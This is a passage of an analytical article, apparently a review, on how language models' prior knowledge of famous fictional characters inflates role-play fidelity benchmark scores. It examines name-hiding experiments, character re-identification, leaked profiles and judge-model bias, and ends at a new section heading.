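The researchers helped Qwen, however, by having a second model grade the replies and discarding any that didn't clearly show the intended trait. If Qwen knew nothing about a character and wrote something bland, the reply probably didn't count. Names also had an advantage unrelated to knowledge, because Qwen often wouldn't show a harmful trait when told to directly. With trait words alone, 18 of 54 morally loaded scales had too few usable replies at the harmful end, compared with 5 with names alone. The table largely avoids this problem by including only traits for which all three prompts gave enough replies.

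None of these figures measures accuracy about an individual character. Suppose every volunteer had confused Harry Potter with Voldemort and swapped their ratings. The correlations in H, such as the one between kindness and forgiveness, would be exactly the same, because a correlation across characters doesn't depend on which character got which ratings. L doesn't contain a separate entry for each character, since the researchers averaged over five characters at each end.

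### The test on 256 held-out characters

In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues did score individual characters, but from quotations instead of names. They chose 256 characters who had not appeared in the prompts and had at least 300 words of dialogue on Wikiquote, a quotation website. They fed each character's lines to Qwen and compared the model's activations with the lists for the 385 usable traits to get a personality profile. The median correlation between a character's profile and the human ratings of that character was 0.33, or 0.40 on the 195 traits where the model's scores best matched the raters'. For Michael Corleone in *The Godfather*, the correlation on those 195 traits was 0.77.

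This looks like inference from speech, but the experiment doesn't rule out that Qwen recognised the characters. They were "held out" only in that the researchers hadn't used them to build the trait lists. They may well have appeared in Qwen's training data, and the lines on Wikiquote are the ones people repeat most. Geng and colleagues checked that the quotations contained almost no explicit trait words, so the model couldn't simply match words like "ruthless", but they don't report asking it who was speaking. GPT-4o recognised nearly all of Jiang and Ferraro's excerpts, though it is a much stronger model than Qwen 7B.

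Qwen's mistakes are some evidence that it didn't recognise the characters. Raters consider Little John, Robin Hood's companion, warm, but his blunt lines led Qwen to give him a cold and self-interested profile, with a correlation of −0.51. Aladdin's clever talk made him seem studious. If Qwen had recognised these characters and relied on their reputations, it should have got them right. In these cases, at least, it was most likely responding mainly to how they talk. An easy further check would be to ask the model to name each speaker and compare the correlations for those it can and can't identify.

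### Asking a base model

All the personality results above come from instruction-tuned models, which makes a bland answer hard to interpret. GPT-3.5 may have given Ursula a high score for agreeableness because it had learned too little about her or because its developers trained it to be agreeable. Huang and colleagues suspect such a positive bias, since the heroes they tested scored much like the model's default. A base model hasn't had that training, but it also doesn't fill in a questionnaire on request, so the prompt has to be a text whose natural continuation is the answer.

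One option is to have the model continue an unfinished interview. The prompt could begin with the title "An interview with Hermione Granger", include a question about whether she worries before exams, and stop just after her name and a colon, so that the most likely continuation is her reply. The tester would generate many replies, cut each one off before the next question, and have people or a judge model rate them.

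Another option avoids generating text. After "Hermione Granger is a very", the tester reads off the probability that the model gives to "anxious" and to "calm". One of these words may simply be more common, so the comparison also needs an unknown name:

score = log [p(anxious | Hermione) / p(calm | Hermione)] − log [p(anxious | Jane Mills) / p(calm | Jane Mills)]

A positive score means that Hermione's name makes "anxious" more likely, relative to "calm", than Jane's does. Geng and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Joseph Suh and others recovered factors corresponding to the Big Five from the probabilities of trait adjectives. RoleEval applies the same idea to facts by comparing answer letters.

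Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, offer a way to think about what a name does in such a text. They treat a base model as a mixture of all the people whose writing it trained on. Written as a sum over possible speakers, the probability of the next utterance u after a text c is:

p(u | c) = Σ p(z | c) × p(u | c, z)

Each z is a possible speaker, including that person's beliefs, mood and aims. The first factor is the probability that this speaker is talking, given the text so far. The second is the probability that such a speaker would say u. More context rules out more speakers, and Kang and colleagues call the model "bound" to a persona once the context has narrowed the mixture enough.

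A short description can fit many different people. If the speaker is described as a retired bus driver in Leeds, a model may produce a cheerful grandfather in one run and a bitter widower in the next. Kang and colleagues don't regard this as an error, because both men fit the description. They recommend giving the model a long life story or a sample of the person's own conversation to get one consistent person.

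A famous name should have the same effect in two words. When "Hermione Granger" precedes a line of speech in the training text, the speaker is nearly always the same girl, and thousands of pages describe her friends, habits and fears. The name therefore removes nearly every other speaker from the sum over possible speakers. A three-sentence profile may add little to the name because most of what it says is already true of the remaining speakers. This argument extends Kang and colleagues' theory, which they tested on Reddit threads, conversations with AI assistants and task-based dialogues, but not on fictional characters.

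A model given only a famous name can still produce different versions of the character, because fan fiction contains many Hermiones, including some who are in love with Draco Malfoy. A base model asked for an interview with her might draw heavily on fan writing, since Rowling's novels contain few interviews. It could also produce an interview with Emma Watson, who played her in the films.

Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the base models' replies were generally closer to what people had written. In one task, a person with a list of private preferences plans a day out with an assistant, who opens by asking how they are. The human and the base model both replied that they were fine. The instruction-tuned model gave a similar reply but immediately added a request for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. The tuned models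 expressed 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per utterance in this task, compared with 0.9 for humans and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models.

The base models had their own faults, including occasional out-of-place replies, but the tuned models' habit of using everything at once could easily affect role-play. A tuned model told that it is Hermione may mention the library, the school rules and her top marks in reply to "Good morning". Rowling's Hermione would probably just say good morning back, but a judge looking for signs of Hermione might score that reply lower.

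## How does prior knowledge get into a fidelity score?

A model can answer from memory only if it recognises the character, most obviously by name. Prior knowledge can also enter through other language models used in the test. One that already knows the story may have written the character's profile, and another may mark the answers.

An item from LifeChoice, the multiple-choice test of characters' decisions, shows several of these routes. *Character is Destiny* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the test with Jean Valjean, the hero of Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Valjean is a former convict who has become a town mayor under another name. A court is about to convict an innocent man who looks like him. The model must choose whether Valjean keeps silent, persuades the man to run away, reveals the truth in court or looks for a legal loophole. In the novel, Valjean goes to court and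 reveals who he is.

A careful reader could infer this from the earlier chapters, in which a bishop's mercy leads Valjean to live honestly, but someone who has seen the musical could remember it.

### The character's name

The question begins "You will play the role of Jean Valjean", and the name is enough to bring in what the model has learned about him. To measure how well a model can answer from a name alone, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the questions in RoleAgentBench without giving it the script or any other information about the characters. They then asked the same questions of an agent that could look things up in the script. They compared two famous series, *Harry Potter* and *Friends*, with two less famous ones, *Alias* and *Degrassi: The Next Generation*.

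| Task | Information | Famous series | Less famous series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about oneself | Name only | 82.5% | 55.0% |
| Facts about oneself | Name and script | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| Reactions to different people | Name only | 57.6% | 24.3% |
| Reactions to different people | Name and script | 77.8% | 54.9% |

The questions about oneself are true-or-false, so 55.0% is close to guessing. The script narrowed the gap between the famous and less famous series but didn't close it. The remaining gap could come from recall, or the questions about *Harry Potter* and *Friends* could be easier. With only two series on each side, it's hard to tell which.

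Fame mattered much less for open-ended replies. When GPT-3.5 was given only the names, its replies won 29.4% of comparisons for the famous series and 26.7% for the others. Knowing a character seems to have helped mainly when the question had a fixed answer.

### Clues that remain without the name

Peng and Chen replaced the played character's name with a placeholder but left other names alone. In one example, Professor McGonagall asks Draco Malfoy whether he remembers provoking Harry Potter during their first flying lesson. Even without Malfoy's name, the question mentions Potter, Quidditch and Gryffindor. The model's reply calls Potter a "mudblood-loving Gryffindor". The word "mudblood" first appears in the second *Harry Potter* story, whereas the benchmark's script is for the first, so it may well have come from the model's training, though the profile could also have contained it. Peng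 and Chen acknowledge that companions' names, nicknames and well-known traits can all reveal who a character is.

Replacing every name wouldn't disguise Valjean either, because probably few other novels have a convict turned mayor who must decide whether to save his double from prison.

In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect of names and places while building a test for personal assistants. They based four simulated users on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*. Each user has 28 preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as whether it should ask before acting. A model given the character's identity predicted 53.2% of the preferences correctly. When instead given a profile with the names, workplaces and places replaced, it predicted 46.4% correctly, close to the chance level of 45.2%.

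The difference is about eight of the 112 preferences, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Li and colleagues also chose some preferences themselves where the transcripts gave no evidence, and no model could have learned those in training. But the disguise apparently worked, even though the profiles kept each character's personality and way of speaking. By contrast, GPT-4o could usually still identify excerpts from scripts and novels after Jiang and Ferraro changed the names. An excerpt contains events and conversations that a model can recognise, and a profile may contain few of either.

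### An answer that is already in print

Xu and colleagues built LifeChoice from study guides on the website SuperSummary, in which literary experts summarise the chapters, describe the characters and analyse the book. GPT-4 read each guide and identified the characters' important decisions and the motives behind them. It then wrote a question for each decision, with the character's actual choice as the right answer and three alternatives that a random person might plausibly choose. Ten students removed poor questions. The model under test gets a profile built from the story before the decision, because the full text is usually too long.

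Novels, reviews and study guides therefore already contain the right answer. During pretraining, a model learns to predict how a sentence about Valjean's visit to the court continues, and in nearly every such sentence he gives himself up. The model then only has to recognise that outcome among four options, which it can do without having seen LifeChoice or remembering any of Hugo's wording.

Xu and colleagues tried to limit the effect of prior knowledge by excluding books with more than 5,000 reviews on Douban, a Chinese review site, and replacing the names of characters and places with placeholders. They also compared GPT-4's accuracy on books with different numbers of reviews, including thirty published too recently to be in its training data. Accuracy was clearly higher for books with more than 5,000 reviews. For books with fewer, it was about the same as for the new books, so they concluded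 that leaked plots had little effect on results for the books they kept.

This is a useful measurement of recall. Because the names had already been removed, it also suggests that GPT-4 could recognise popular books from their plots. But popular books may be easier for other reasons. GPT-4 did better on fantasy, science fiction and romance than on crime and mystery, so a different mix of genres could explain part of the difference. Douban is also an odd measure of popularity, since a novel that is famous in English may have few Chinese reviews. And *Les Misérables* is a surprising illustration for a dataset that is supposed to leave out very popular books.

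Two other results support Xu and colleagues' conclusion. When GPT-4 received only passages found by a keyword search, it answered 26.1% of the questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options. In a separate check on 40 characters, its accuracy was near 25% when it had only an early part of the story, and tended to improve as it got more. A model that remembered the plots should have done better in both cases, although a shorter text also makes the book harder to recognise.

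GPT-4 scored 68.0% with the best kind of profile. Three students scored 92.0% on novels they had never heard of after reading each story up to the decision, so a high score is possible by inference alone.

Later users haven't always kept the precautions. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) included LifeChoice among ten tests of how well models simulate people. The paper's sample item is about Amelia Choquet, a police cadet in Louise Penny's *A Great Reckoning*. It gives her real name, and her biography mentions Armand Gamache and the village of Three Pines, which would identify the series to anyone who has read it. GPT-5.4 scored 87% on a sample of the questions, compared with 60% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

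Sun and colleagues discuss contamination only as an overlap with CoSER, the large collection of scenes from novels. They found 39 books in both datasets, covering 151 LifeChoice questions. They consider this a possible problem for models trained on CoSER but not for general-purpose models. They are right about the overlap, but a general-purpose model may have learned the same plots in pretraining. Xu and colleagues based their threshold of 5,000 reviews on a GPT-4 model from 2023, and books that were new then may no longer be new to GPT-5.4. Its 87% score could reflect better reasoning, better recall or both.

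Tests of written dialogue also use published text as the reference, but recitation seems to matter less there. One CoSER scene comes from *Pride and Prejudice*, where Mr Bennet calls Elizabeth into his study to discuss a letter about her rumoured engagement to Mr Darcy. The reference is Austen's own dialogue. GPT-4o almost certainly knew the novel, but its version shared almost no phrases with the reference, and the judge gave it only 34.5 out of 100 for character fidelity, mainly because its Mr Bennet was warm instead of sardonic. Sun and colleagues report that word overlap with the original is typically very low on CoSER (a BLEU score of about 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match).

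### Ratings from public fan pages

The reference ratings can be in the training data too. InCharacter takes its ratings from fans' votes on the Personality Database, whose pages are public. If a model has trained on the page about Hermione, it can repeat the fans' ratings without working anything out from her profile. It might also have learned them from forums where people discuss her type.

This route is hard to detect because a model that had learned about Hermione only from the novels would often describe her as fans do. Peng and Chen provide a little indirect evidence for it. When they hid the character's name in prompts and added personality information, four-letter types improved the role-play more than Big Five scores did. They suggest this is because training data contains more discussion of characters in terms of four-letter types, which are also more common on the Personality Database.

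That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The two comparisons also used different characters, because only 9 of CharacterEval's 77 characters had Big Five scores, whereas 43 had four-letter types. Even if the explanation is right, it would show that models know what the types mean, not that they remember how fans voted on a particular character. So far, only an argument supports this route. A more informative test would use characters whose fan ratings differ from those of people who have just read the text, and check which ratings the model matches.

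### Text written by a model that knows the story

In some LifeChoice experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the profiles by summarising the story piece by piece, and was supposed to use only the text it was given. But a model whose training data covered the novel's ending may add a later event, or describe a character in a way that fits a choice he hasn't made yet. The model under test could then infer the right answer from the profile without using any prior knowledge of its own.

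Xu and colleagues' illustrations show how easily later events can get included. In the scenario for Valjean, he has already adopted Cosette, but in Hugo's novel he doesn't fetch her until after the trial. GPT-4 wrote the scenario with a guide to the whole book in its prompt, so this detail needn't have come from its training. Another illustration, a description of Jaime Lannister, includes Cersei deceiving him over an agreement to fight the White Walkers. That happens in the television series *Game of Thrones*, beyond the point George R. R. Martin's published novels had reached. The paper doesn't make clear whether a model wrote this description or the researchers made it up as an example, but the information can't have come from the preceding chapters.

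Reference answers can have the same problem, since GPT-4 helped write those in RoleAgentBench. In one, McGonagall looks back on Harry's first year and says that he and Ron arrived at Hogwarts "in a most unconventional manner". This sounds like the flying car, which they take at the start of their second year. A model that made the same mistake would match the reference better than one that followed the script.

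A profile that leaks the answer could raise the score a great deal. When Xu and colleagues added the character's motive to the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.9% to 95.5%. The motive given for Valjean includes his decision to turn himself in, and one such sentence in a profile would give away the answer.

GPT-3.5 probably didn't often use knowledge of later events in the character profiles it wrote. GPT-4 scored only 45.4% and 47.0% with the two kinds of GPT-3.5 profile, compared with 55.2% using the experts' character descriptions from SuperSummary. But the experts had read to the end, so hindsight may have shaped their descriptions too. Xu and colleagues cut each description off at the decision, which removes later events but not the effects of hindsight. An expert who knows that Valjean will confess may emphasise his honesty from the start. GPT-4 also used the same guides to write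 the questions. Hindsight or the shared source may explain the higher score, or the experts may simply have written better descriptions. These scores can't separate the explanations.

### A judge that knows the character

LifeChoice is scored against a fixed answer, as *TRACE Bench* (2026) notes, so it doesn't need a judge model. A judge scoring an open reply has to compare it with something less definite, and the judge's own knowledge may affect the comparison.

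In the original RoleAgentBench comparison prompt, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the character's name, a summary of the script, the question and two replies. They told it to consider relevance, overall quality and how well each reply reflected the character. The prompt contained no profile, so GPT-4 had to rely on the summary or its prior knowledge of the character.

Peng and Chen adapted this prompt for GPT-4o mini. They added the profile and a reference answer, and told the judge to prefer a distinctive speaking style and more knowledge and memories of the character, "the richer, the better". The judge is supposed to base its assessment of that knowledge on the reference answer when there is one.

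One benchmark question is about how Harry felt while the Sorting Hat was choosing his house. The reference answer is that he was nervous and asked not to go to Slytherin. Suppose two models give this answer, but one adds that the hat thought he would do well there. The detail is correct, but it isn't in the reference. A judge that knows the story may count it as richer knowledge, while one that doesn't may treat it as an invention. A model that had only a profile without this detail could not know it.

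Some tests explicitly reward recall. In *Towards Customized Multimodal Role-Play* (2026), a judge scores "Memorization" from 1 to 7, based on how accurately and fully the model recalls the people, events and objects in the character's life. Rewarding recall makes sense when evaluating a chatbot, but not when testing inference.

Fixed scoring rubrics may also encourage judges to rely on what they already know about a character. *TRACE Bench* points out that a rubric can require a score for a quality even when the conversation gives no evidence of it. If Hermione has only said good morning, a judge that must rate her knowledge or personality may base the score on her reputation.

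*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a more basic skill, whether judge models can tell who is speaking. Models received a short exchange, the first speaker's name and profiles of four characters, and had to pick which of the four replied. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, while people scored 90.8% on a smaller set of questions.

In one example, Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand him and says that Malfoy is up to something. The reply tells Harry that he's getting obsessed. Harry's thought makes it fairly obvious that he is talking to Ron, but a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 75% chance that the reply came from Hermione and 10% that it came from Ron, because it sounded measured and logical. A judge that made this kind of mistake would mark down a good portrayal of Ron for not sounding like the usual idea of him.

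These results make judges look worse than they would on ordinary dialogue, because Zhou and colleagues discarded every question on which another model, Qwen-max, gave the right speaker more than a 50% chance. The human participants answered questions that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence, so the human and model scores aren't directly comparable. The models are also from 2025. More importantly, *PersonaEval* doesn't test whether judges give higher scores to characters they know. Gemini could have taken its idea of Hermione from her profile as easily as from training.

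Model judges and people sometimes disagree. On RoleAgentBench's open replies, GPT-4 agreed with three human evaluators 25%, 35% and 56% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 50% to 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues call this strong agreement, which seems overstated. But the disagreement could have many causes, so it doesn't show that familiarity with the character raises scores. That claim still needs to be measured. A tester could have a judge score the same replies with the real names and with placeholders, then compare the change for famous and invented characters.

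### What hiding the name leaves open

Hiding the name of the character being played removes the most direct clue, and scores often fall when testers do it. But the model can still recall the plot or the fans' ratings if it recognises the character from other details. If mentions of Potter and Quidditch are enough to identify Malfoy, the model can use everything it knows about him.

Hiding a character's name does not fix a contaminated profile. If Jaime's description includes an event from later in the story, the description is just as informative after a placeholder replaces his name.

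Replacing the names also needn't affect the judge. Peng and Chen restored the real names before scoring so that the change wouldn't interfere with the evaluation. InCharacter, by contrast, hid the name only from the judge. A tester could hide it from both the model and the judge, but the replies would need editing too, because a judge that reads a sneering remark about Longbottom's Remembrall will probably identify the speaker as Malfoy.

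## How far do role-play scores fall when the character's name is hidden?

A model that plays Draco Malfoy well only because it has read about him should do worse when it doesn't know it is playing him. Peng and Chen tested this by running the same role-play tests with and without the character's name in the prompt. Hiding the name lowered most scores slightly, and the drop on the main measure of fidelity was statistically significant for only one of three models.

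In an example on their conference poster, a model told only to act as Harry Potter and answer a question replies that this sounds like something Professor Flitwick would spring on the class. The request doesn't mention Flitwick, so he must come from the model's prior knowledge.

### The experiment

Name hiding replaces only the played character's name with a neutral placeholder, so a model playing Malfoy still sees the names Potter and Longbottom. Peng and Chen restored the real name before judging, because the judge might otherwise have marked a reply down for its odd placeholder.

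The study tested three instruction-tuned models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) on the 77 characters in CharacterEval and 54 from RoleAgentBench.

CharacterEval's judge scores each reply on twelve qualities. Seven, such as fluency and empathy, concern conversation in general. The other five make up "character consistency", the part that measures persona fidelity.

On RoleAgentBench, GPT-4o mini picked the better of two replies. Peng and Chen ran every comparison twice, swapping the order, because a judge may favour the reply it reads first. The win rate measures how often one version wins but not by how much, so a small but consistent difference can produce a lopsided result.

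### A fall of less than a tenth of a point

These are the average scores for character consistency on CharacterEval:

| Model | Name shown | Name hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | −0.092 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | +0.006 |

When the character's name was hidden, GPT-4o's score fell by about 3%, which was the only significant drop. Gemini's score fell by less than 1%, and Llama's rose very slightly.

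The twelve separate qualities show a more regular pattern. GPT-4o's score fell on all twelve, Gemini's on eleven and Llama's on eight, a total of 31 falls out of 36. Five of GPT-4o's falls were individually significant, but none of Gemini's or Llama's were. The 36 results aren't independent, because the judge scored the same replies on all twelve qualities, and a batch of slightly worse replies would lower most of the scores together. The 31 falls are therefore weaker evidence that the name matters than 31 falls in 36 independent results, which would be very unlikely if the name made no difference.

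Peng and Chen go further than the CharacterEval figures justify when they conclude that hiding the name "degrades performance" across both tests and that visible names mask a model's true capability. GPT-4o's score did fall, but the experiment found no clear effect on fidelity for the other two models. GPT-4o's fall was only a quarter of the gap between it and Gemini when both had the names, and the ranking of the three models stayed the same.

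A small effect can still matter when two models are close. GPT-4o trailed Llama by 0.023 points when the names were shown, which is practically a tie, but the gap was 0.121 when they were hidden. The second comparison is more useful for choosing between the two to play newly written characters.

### Which scores fell

If the name mainly helped GPT-4o remember facts, its knowledge scores should have fallen the most. They hardly moved:

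| GPT-4o's score for | Name shown | Name hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing knowledge of the character | 2.509 | 2.461 | −0.048 |
| Accuracy of that knowledge | 3.029 | 2.986 | −0.043 |
| Avoiding invented facts | 3.021 | 2.969 | −0.052 |
| Behaviour in character | 2.839 | 2.607 | −0.232 |
| Speech in character | 3.024 | 2.938 | −0.086 |

Behaviour accounts for half of the total fall. In CharacterEval, behaviour means the actions, expressions and tones that a reply describes, often in brackets, such as a scoff before an insult. Only the last two rows are significant.

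One explanation is that the profile and earlier dialogue already contained the facts GPT-4o needed, and it used the name to judge how theatrical to be. When Peng and Chen read the replies, they noticed that those written with the name had more of the character's own tone and emotion, which they attribute to prior knowledge. But a placeholder may also make a role seem generic, and GPT-4o might have written just as flatly for an unfamiliar character. Giving the character an ordinary new name instead of a placeholder would help separate these explanations.

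All three models came out in 2024 or early 2025 and are several generations old as of late 2026. It's hard to predict how much a current model's score would fall. A current model probably knows more about the characters, so its score could fall further when the name is hidden. But it is also better at identifying characters from the remaining clues, and at playing characters it doesn't know.

Names still affect some newer models. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), replacing all the characters' names lowered the scores of four models, including Qwen3.8-Max, by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points on a multiple-choice test.

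### What Malfoy still knew

A small fall could mean that the models needed little prior knowledge because the prompt gave them enough information. It could also mean that they had little to begin with, since many of CharacterEval's characters may be obscure to an American model. Either explanation would reassure anyone who relies on the test. But the models may also have recognised the characters without their names, in which case hiding the names would have failed to remove the contamination.

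Malfoy's replies to Professor McGonagall's question about the flying lesson show how hard it can be to tell. With the name shown, the model's Malfoy scoffs, calls Longbottom an idiot and says that Potter should be thanking him. With the name hidden, he calmly admits that he remembers. He then describes showing Potter "Longbottom's Remembrall" and wondering whether "the fat lump" could reach it on the roof, and ends with the "mudblood" insult.

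The second reply contains many details that McGonagall didn't mention, but most of them are weak evidence of recall. In Rowling's novel, Malfoy threatens to leave the Remembrall up a tree. The roof and the phrase "fat lump" come from the film. RoleAgentBench is built from scripts, so the model could have taken both details from its prompt.

"Mudblood" is harder to explain this way, because the word doesn't appear until the second story. Unless the profile included it, the word came from the model's training data.

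The model very probably identified its character as Malfoy, since few hostile pupils provoked Potter in his first flying lesson. But the insult alone doesn't prove this, because a model could have produced the same one with only the information that it was playing a hostile pupil at Hogwarts.

### Why the measured fall is a lower limit

Re-identification happens when a model recognises a character from the remaining clues after the name has been removed. The model's score for that character should stay roughly the same, so including it in the average makes the effect of hiding names look smaller.

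A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the model recognises every character when it has the name, and still recognises a share r of them without it. Suppose also that a recognised character keeps its full score, and that losing track of a character lowers the score by E on average. The measured fall F is then:

F = (1 − r) × E

so

E = F / (1 − r)

GPT-4o's score fell by 0.092 when the character's name was hidden. If the model re-identified none of the characters, the full effect of knowing the character was 0.092. If it re-identified half of them, the effect was 0.184, and if it re-identified nine in ten, the effect was 0.92, which would be a very large difference on a five-point scale. Nobody measured how many characters it re-identified, so the experiment is compatible with all three values.

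The calculation is inconclusive for Llama because a change of about zero could mean either that knowing the character didn't improve its scores or that it recognised nearly all the characters without their names.

The measured fall is a lower limit on the effect of prior knowledge only if the placeholder does not itself lower scores. A placeholder can make a conversation harder to follow, and it removes clues about the character's sex or nationality that any reader would use. If GPT-4o lost points for these reasons, part of the 0.092 fall has nothing to do with prior knowledge. Models that recognise the character despite the placeholder cause the opposite error, making the measured fall too small. This second error is probably larger for famous characters with distinctive stories, but that is a guess until someone checks how many the models recognise.

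### Asking the model who it is

A recognition check would supply the missing number. In a separate conversation, the tester gives the same model the exact prompt that the role-playing agent received, with the name hidden, but asks it to identify the character and the work they come from instead of playing the role. The model can answer that it doesn't know. The tester then reports role-play scores separately for recognised and unrecognised characters.

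The best comparison is between each group's scores with the name shown and with it hidden. Comparing one group with the other is less reliable because recognised characters are likely to be more famous and more vividly written, so they may score higher for reasons other than recall. If prior knowledge matters, hiding the name should lower the scores of characters the model can't identify without it and hardly affect the scores of those it still recognises. If both groups' scores fall by the same amount, the placeholder itself is the more likely cause.

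Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the identification half of this check in *SPeCtrum*, although their aim was to learn what kind of information best captures a person's identity. They took profiles of 45 characters from six American television series, including *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, and removed names and identifying places. For example, Central Perk, the café in *Friends*, became "a park". Four models then had to name the character and the series and explain their choice.

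Each profile had up to three parts. One gave demographic facts, such as age and occupation. Another described the character's personality and values, based on questionnaire scores. The third listed things the character loved and hated, and described a typical weekday and weekend. For all four models, the preferences and routines gave the character away most often and the personality description least often. Adding the other two parts to the preferences and routines made no significant difference.

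Plenty of characters are conscientious and disagreeable, but very few have fixed takeaway nights and a particular seat on the sofa, as Sheldon Cooper does. Such details make him easy to recognise, but they also make a profile useful for role-play. Cutting them would hide his identity better but leave the model with much less to work from.

Lee and colleagues treat a correct guess as a success because it shows that the profile captured the character, but in a fidelity test it also means that the model can stop relying on the profile. Their results probably overstate how recognisable an ordinary profile is. Two people who knew the shows checked the profiles, but GPT-4o wrote them from its own knowledge of the series and may have picked the details that language models associate with each character.

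Scores also depend on whether the model chooses the character from a list or answers an open question. In *Characterizing the Investigative Methods of Fictional Detectives with Large Language Models* (2025), 15 models read lists of traits describing how an unnamed detective investigates, then chose among seven detectives, including Hercule Poirot, Columbo and Miss Marple. A model guessing at random would be right one time in seven, and a model with only a vague idea could improve its odds by ruling out some of the options. An open question avoids this, but it fails to detect a model that knows the type of character and story but can't quite recall the name.

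Asking a model who the character is may also prompt recognition that wouldn't have happened otherwise. A model playing a nameless schoolboy might answer McGonagall's question without identifying him, but it will search for a match if asked who he is. The check therefore shows which characters a model can recognise, which may include some it didn't recognise while playing them.

Experience in finance suggests that models may still recognise many characters after careful masking. Finance researchers face a similar problem, because a model that recognises a company may draw on training data about what happened to it later. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), GPT-4o mini named 66.9% of the companies after standard software had masked the names in transcripts, but only 9.0% after a language model had repeatedly rewritten the text to remove clues. Rewriting a character's profile this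 thoroughly might also hide the character's identity, but it could remove the habits and turns of phrase that a role-playing agent is supposed to reproduce.

A tester can also use the check to decide which characters to include. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept a story only if none of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, could continue the text or identify its masked names. The 40 stories that passed were short stories published in 2026 and unpublished Chinese drama scripts. Such a strict rule would probably exclude Malfoy and most other characters in existing tests.

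Hiding names can make researchers too confident that they have removed the effect of prior knowledge if they don't check how much remains. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the name-hidden version of CharacterEval in *From Memory to Behavior* to "minimize confounding effects" from knowledge of famous characters. They tested OLMo 3 7B Instruct, a small model that may well know less about the characters than GPT-4o does. But they compared different ways of writing the prompt, all with the names hidden, so their scores don't show how much prior knowledge remained.

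### Giving the model a personality type instead

Peng and Chen also tried to make up for the missing name by adding the character's personality to the prompt, mainly as a four-letter Myers–Briggs type such as INTJ. In the prompt, they explained the four pairs of traits behind the letters, such as introversion and extraversion, and then gave the character's type.

They got the types in three ways. In the self-report version, the role-playing agent filled in a personality questionnaire as the character. In the interview version, it answered open questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out the type from the answers. The last version used fans' votes from the Personality Database. The comparison covers only the 43 CharacterEval characters with such votes. The scores are again averages for character consistency, all with the name hidden:

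| Model | No type | Self-report | Interview | Fan votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.801 | 2.974 | 2.960 | 2.875 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.254 | 3.282 | 3.262 | 3.289 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.898 | 2.887 | 2.884 | 2.888 |

On this measure, personality information clearly helped GPT-4o, made little difference to Gemini and slightly lowered Llama's scores, although Peng and Chen conclude that it consistently improves role-play.

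GPT-4o's gain also came almost entirely from its behaviour score, which rose from 2.541 to 3.337 with a self-reported personality type. That rise was more than three times the drop when the name was hidden. Its score for accurate knowledge fell from 3.021 to 2.920. The most likely explanation is that the personality text prompted GPT-4o to describe more actions. In the Malfoy example, adding the type INTJ brought back the scoff and added crossed arms. These actions make the role-play livelier, but crossed arms would suit almost any sulky teenager, not Malfoy in particular.

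The results on RoleAgentBench were more favourable. Replies written with the personality information won more often than they lost in 29 of the 36 combinations of three models, two tasks (replying to another character and summarising what the character remembers), two personality systems and three sources of personality information. The best result was 45.5% wins against 26.6% losses. But in a third of the combinations, more than half of the comparisons were ties.

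Peng and Chen expected a type to help more when the character had a pronounced personality, so they looked separately at characters who scored above 60% or below 40% on all four pairs. With Gemini and fan votes, the gain in character consistency was 0.162 points larger for these characters, but with self-reported types it was 0.012 points smaller. For summaries on RoleAgentBench, fan votes helped less with these characters and self-reported types helped more. Peng and Chen see a general tendency towards larger gains, but the pattern looks too uneven to rely on.

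### Why the model's own types worked as well as fans' votes

GPT-4o did better with the types it worked out for itself than with those fans voted for, even though the fans have read the books or watched the series. Gemini did about equally well with either.

The two sources may often give the same four-letter personality type, in which case they add the same text to the prompt. Wang and colleagues found that their best agents agreed with fans' labels about 80% of the time in personality interviews, but those agents had the characters' names.

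A self-generated type may also help without adding any information. A profile that shows a character plotting alone and despising his classmates already implies much of his type. Stating the type draws the model's attention to his personality and gives it an instruction to act on. If the main effect is a more vivid performance, the type's accuracy may not matter much. A tester could check this by giving some characters a deliberately wrong type. If Malfoy scored as well with the type of a warm, sociable peacemaker as with his own, little of the benefit would come from the type's accuracy.

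The benefit may also come from prior knowledge. Fans vote on a character they know by name, so their votes bring outside information back into a prompt that was supposed to exclude it. A type generated by the model would do the same if the agent knew the character's name, or recognised him, when it filled in the questionnaire. To avoid this, the tester should generate the type from the name-hidden profile alone, preferably only for characters the model has failed to identify. This method would also work for a private person, who has no fan votes.

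Peng and Chen also had two psychology graduate students who knew *Harry Potter* well check the personality remedy. The students compared what Gemini wrote for five *Harry Potter* characters with and without personality information, in 288 pairs of replies to other characters and 120 pairs of summaries. A version won only if both students preferred it, and disagreements counted as ties. The versions with personality information did better, which matches the judge model's results, though the students' agreement was only fair to moderate (0.31 for replies and 0.42 for summaries, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

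This evaluation tested the remedy, not the effect of hiding names, so the evidence that hiding a name makes role-play worse comes from judge models and the researchers' own reading of examples. Two *Harry Potter* fans could easily compare Malfoy's replies with and without his name, and they might not agree with CharacterEval's judge that a missing scoff makes him less like Malfoy.

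## What happens when every name in a story is replaced?

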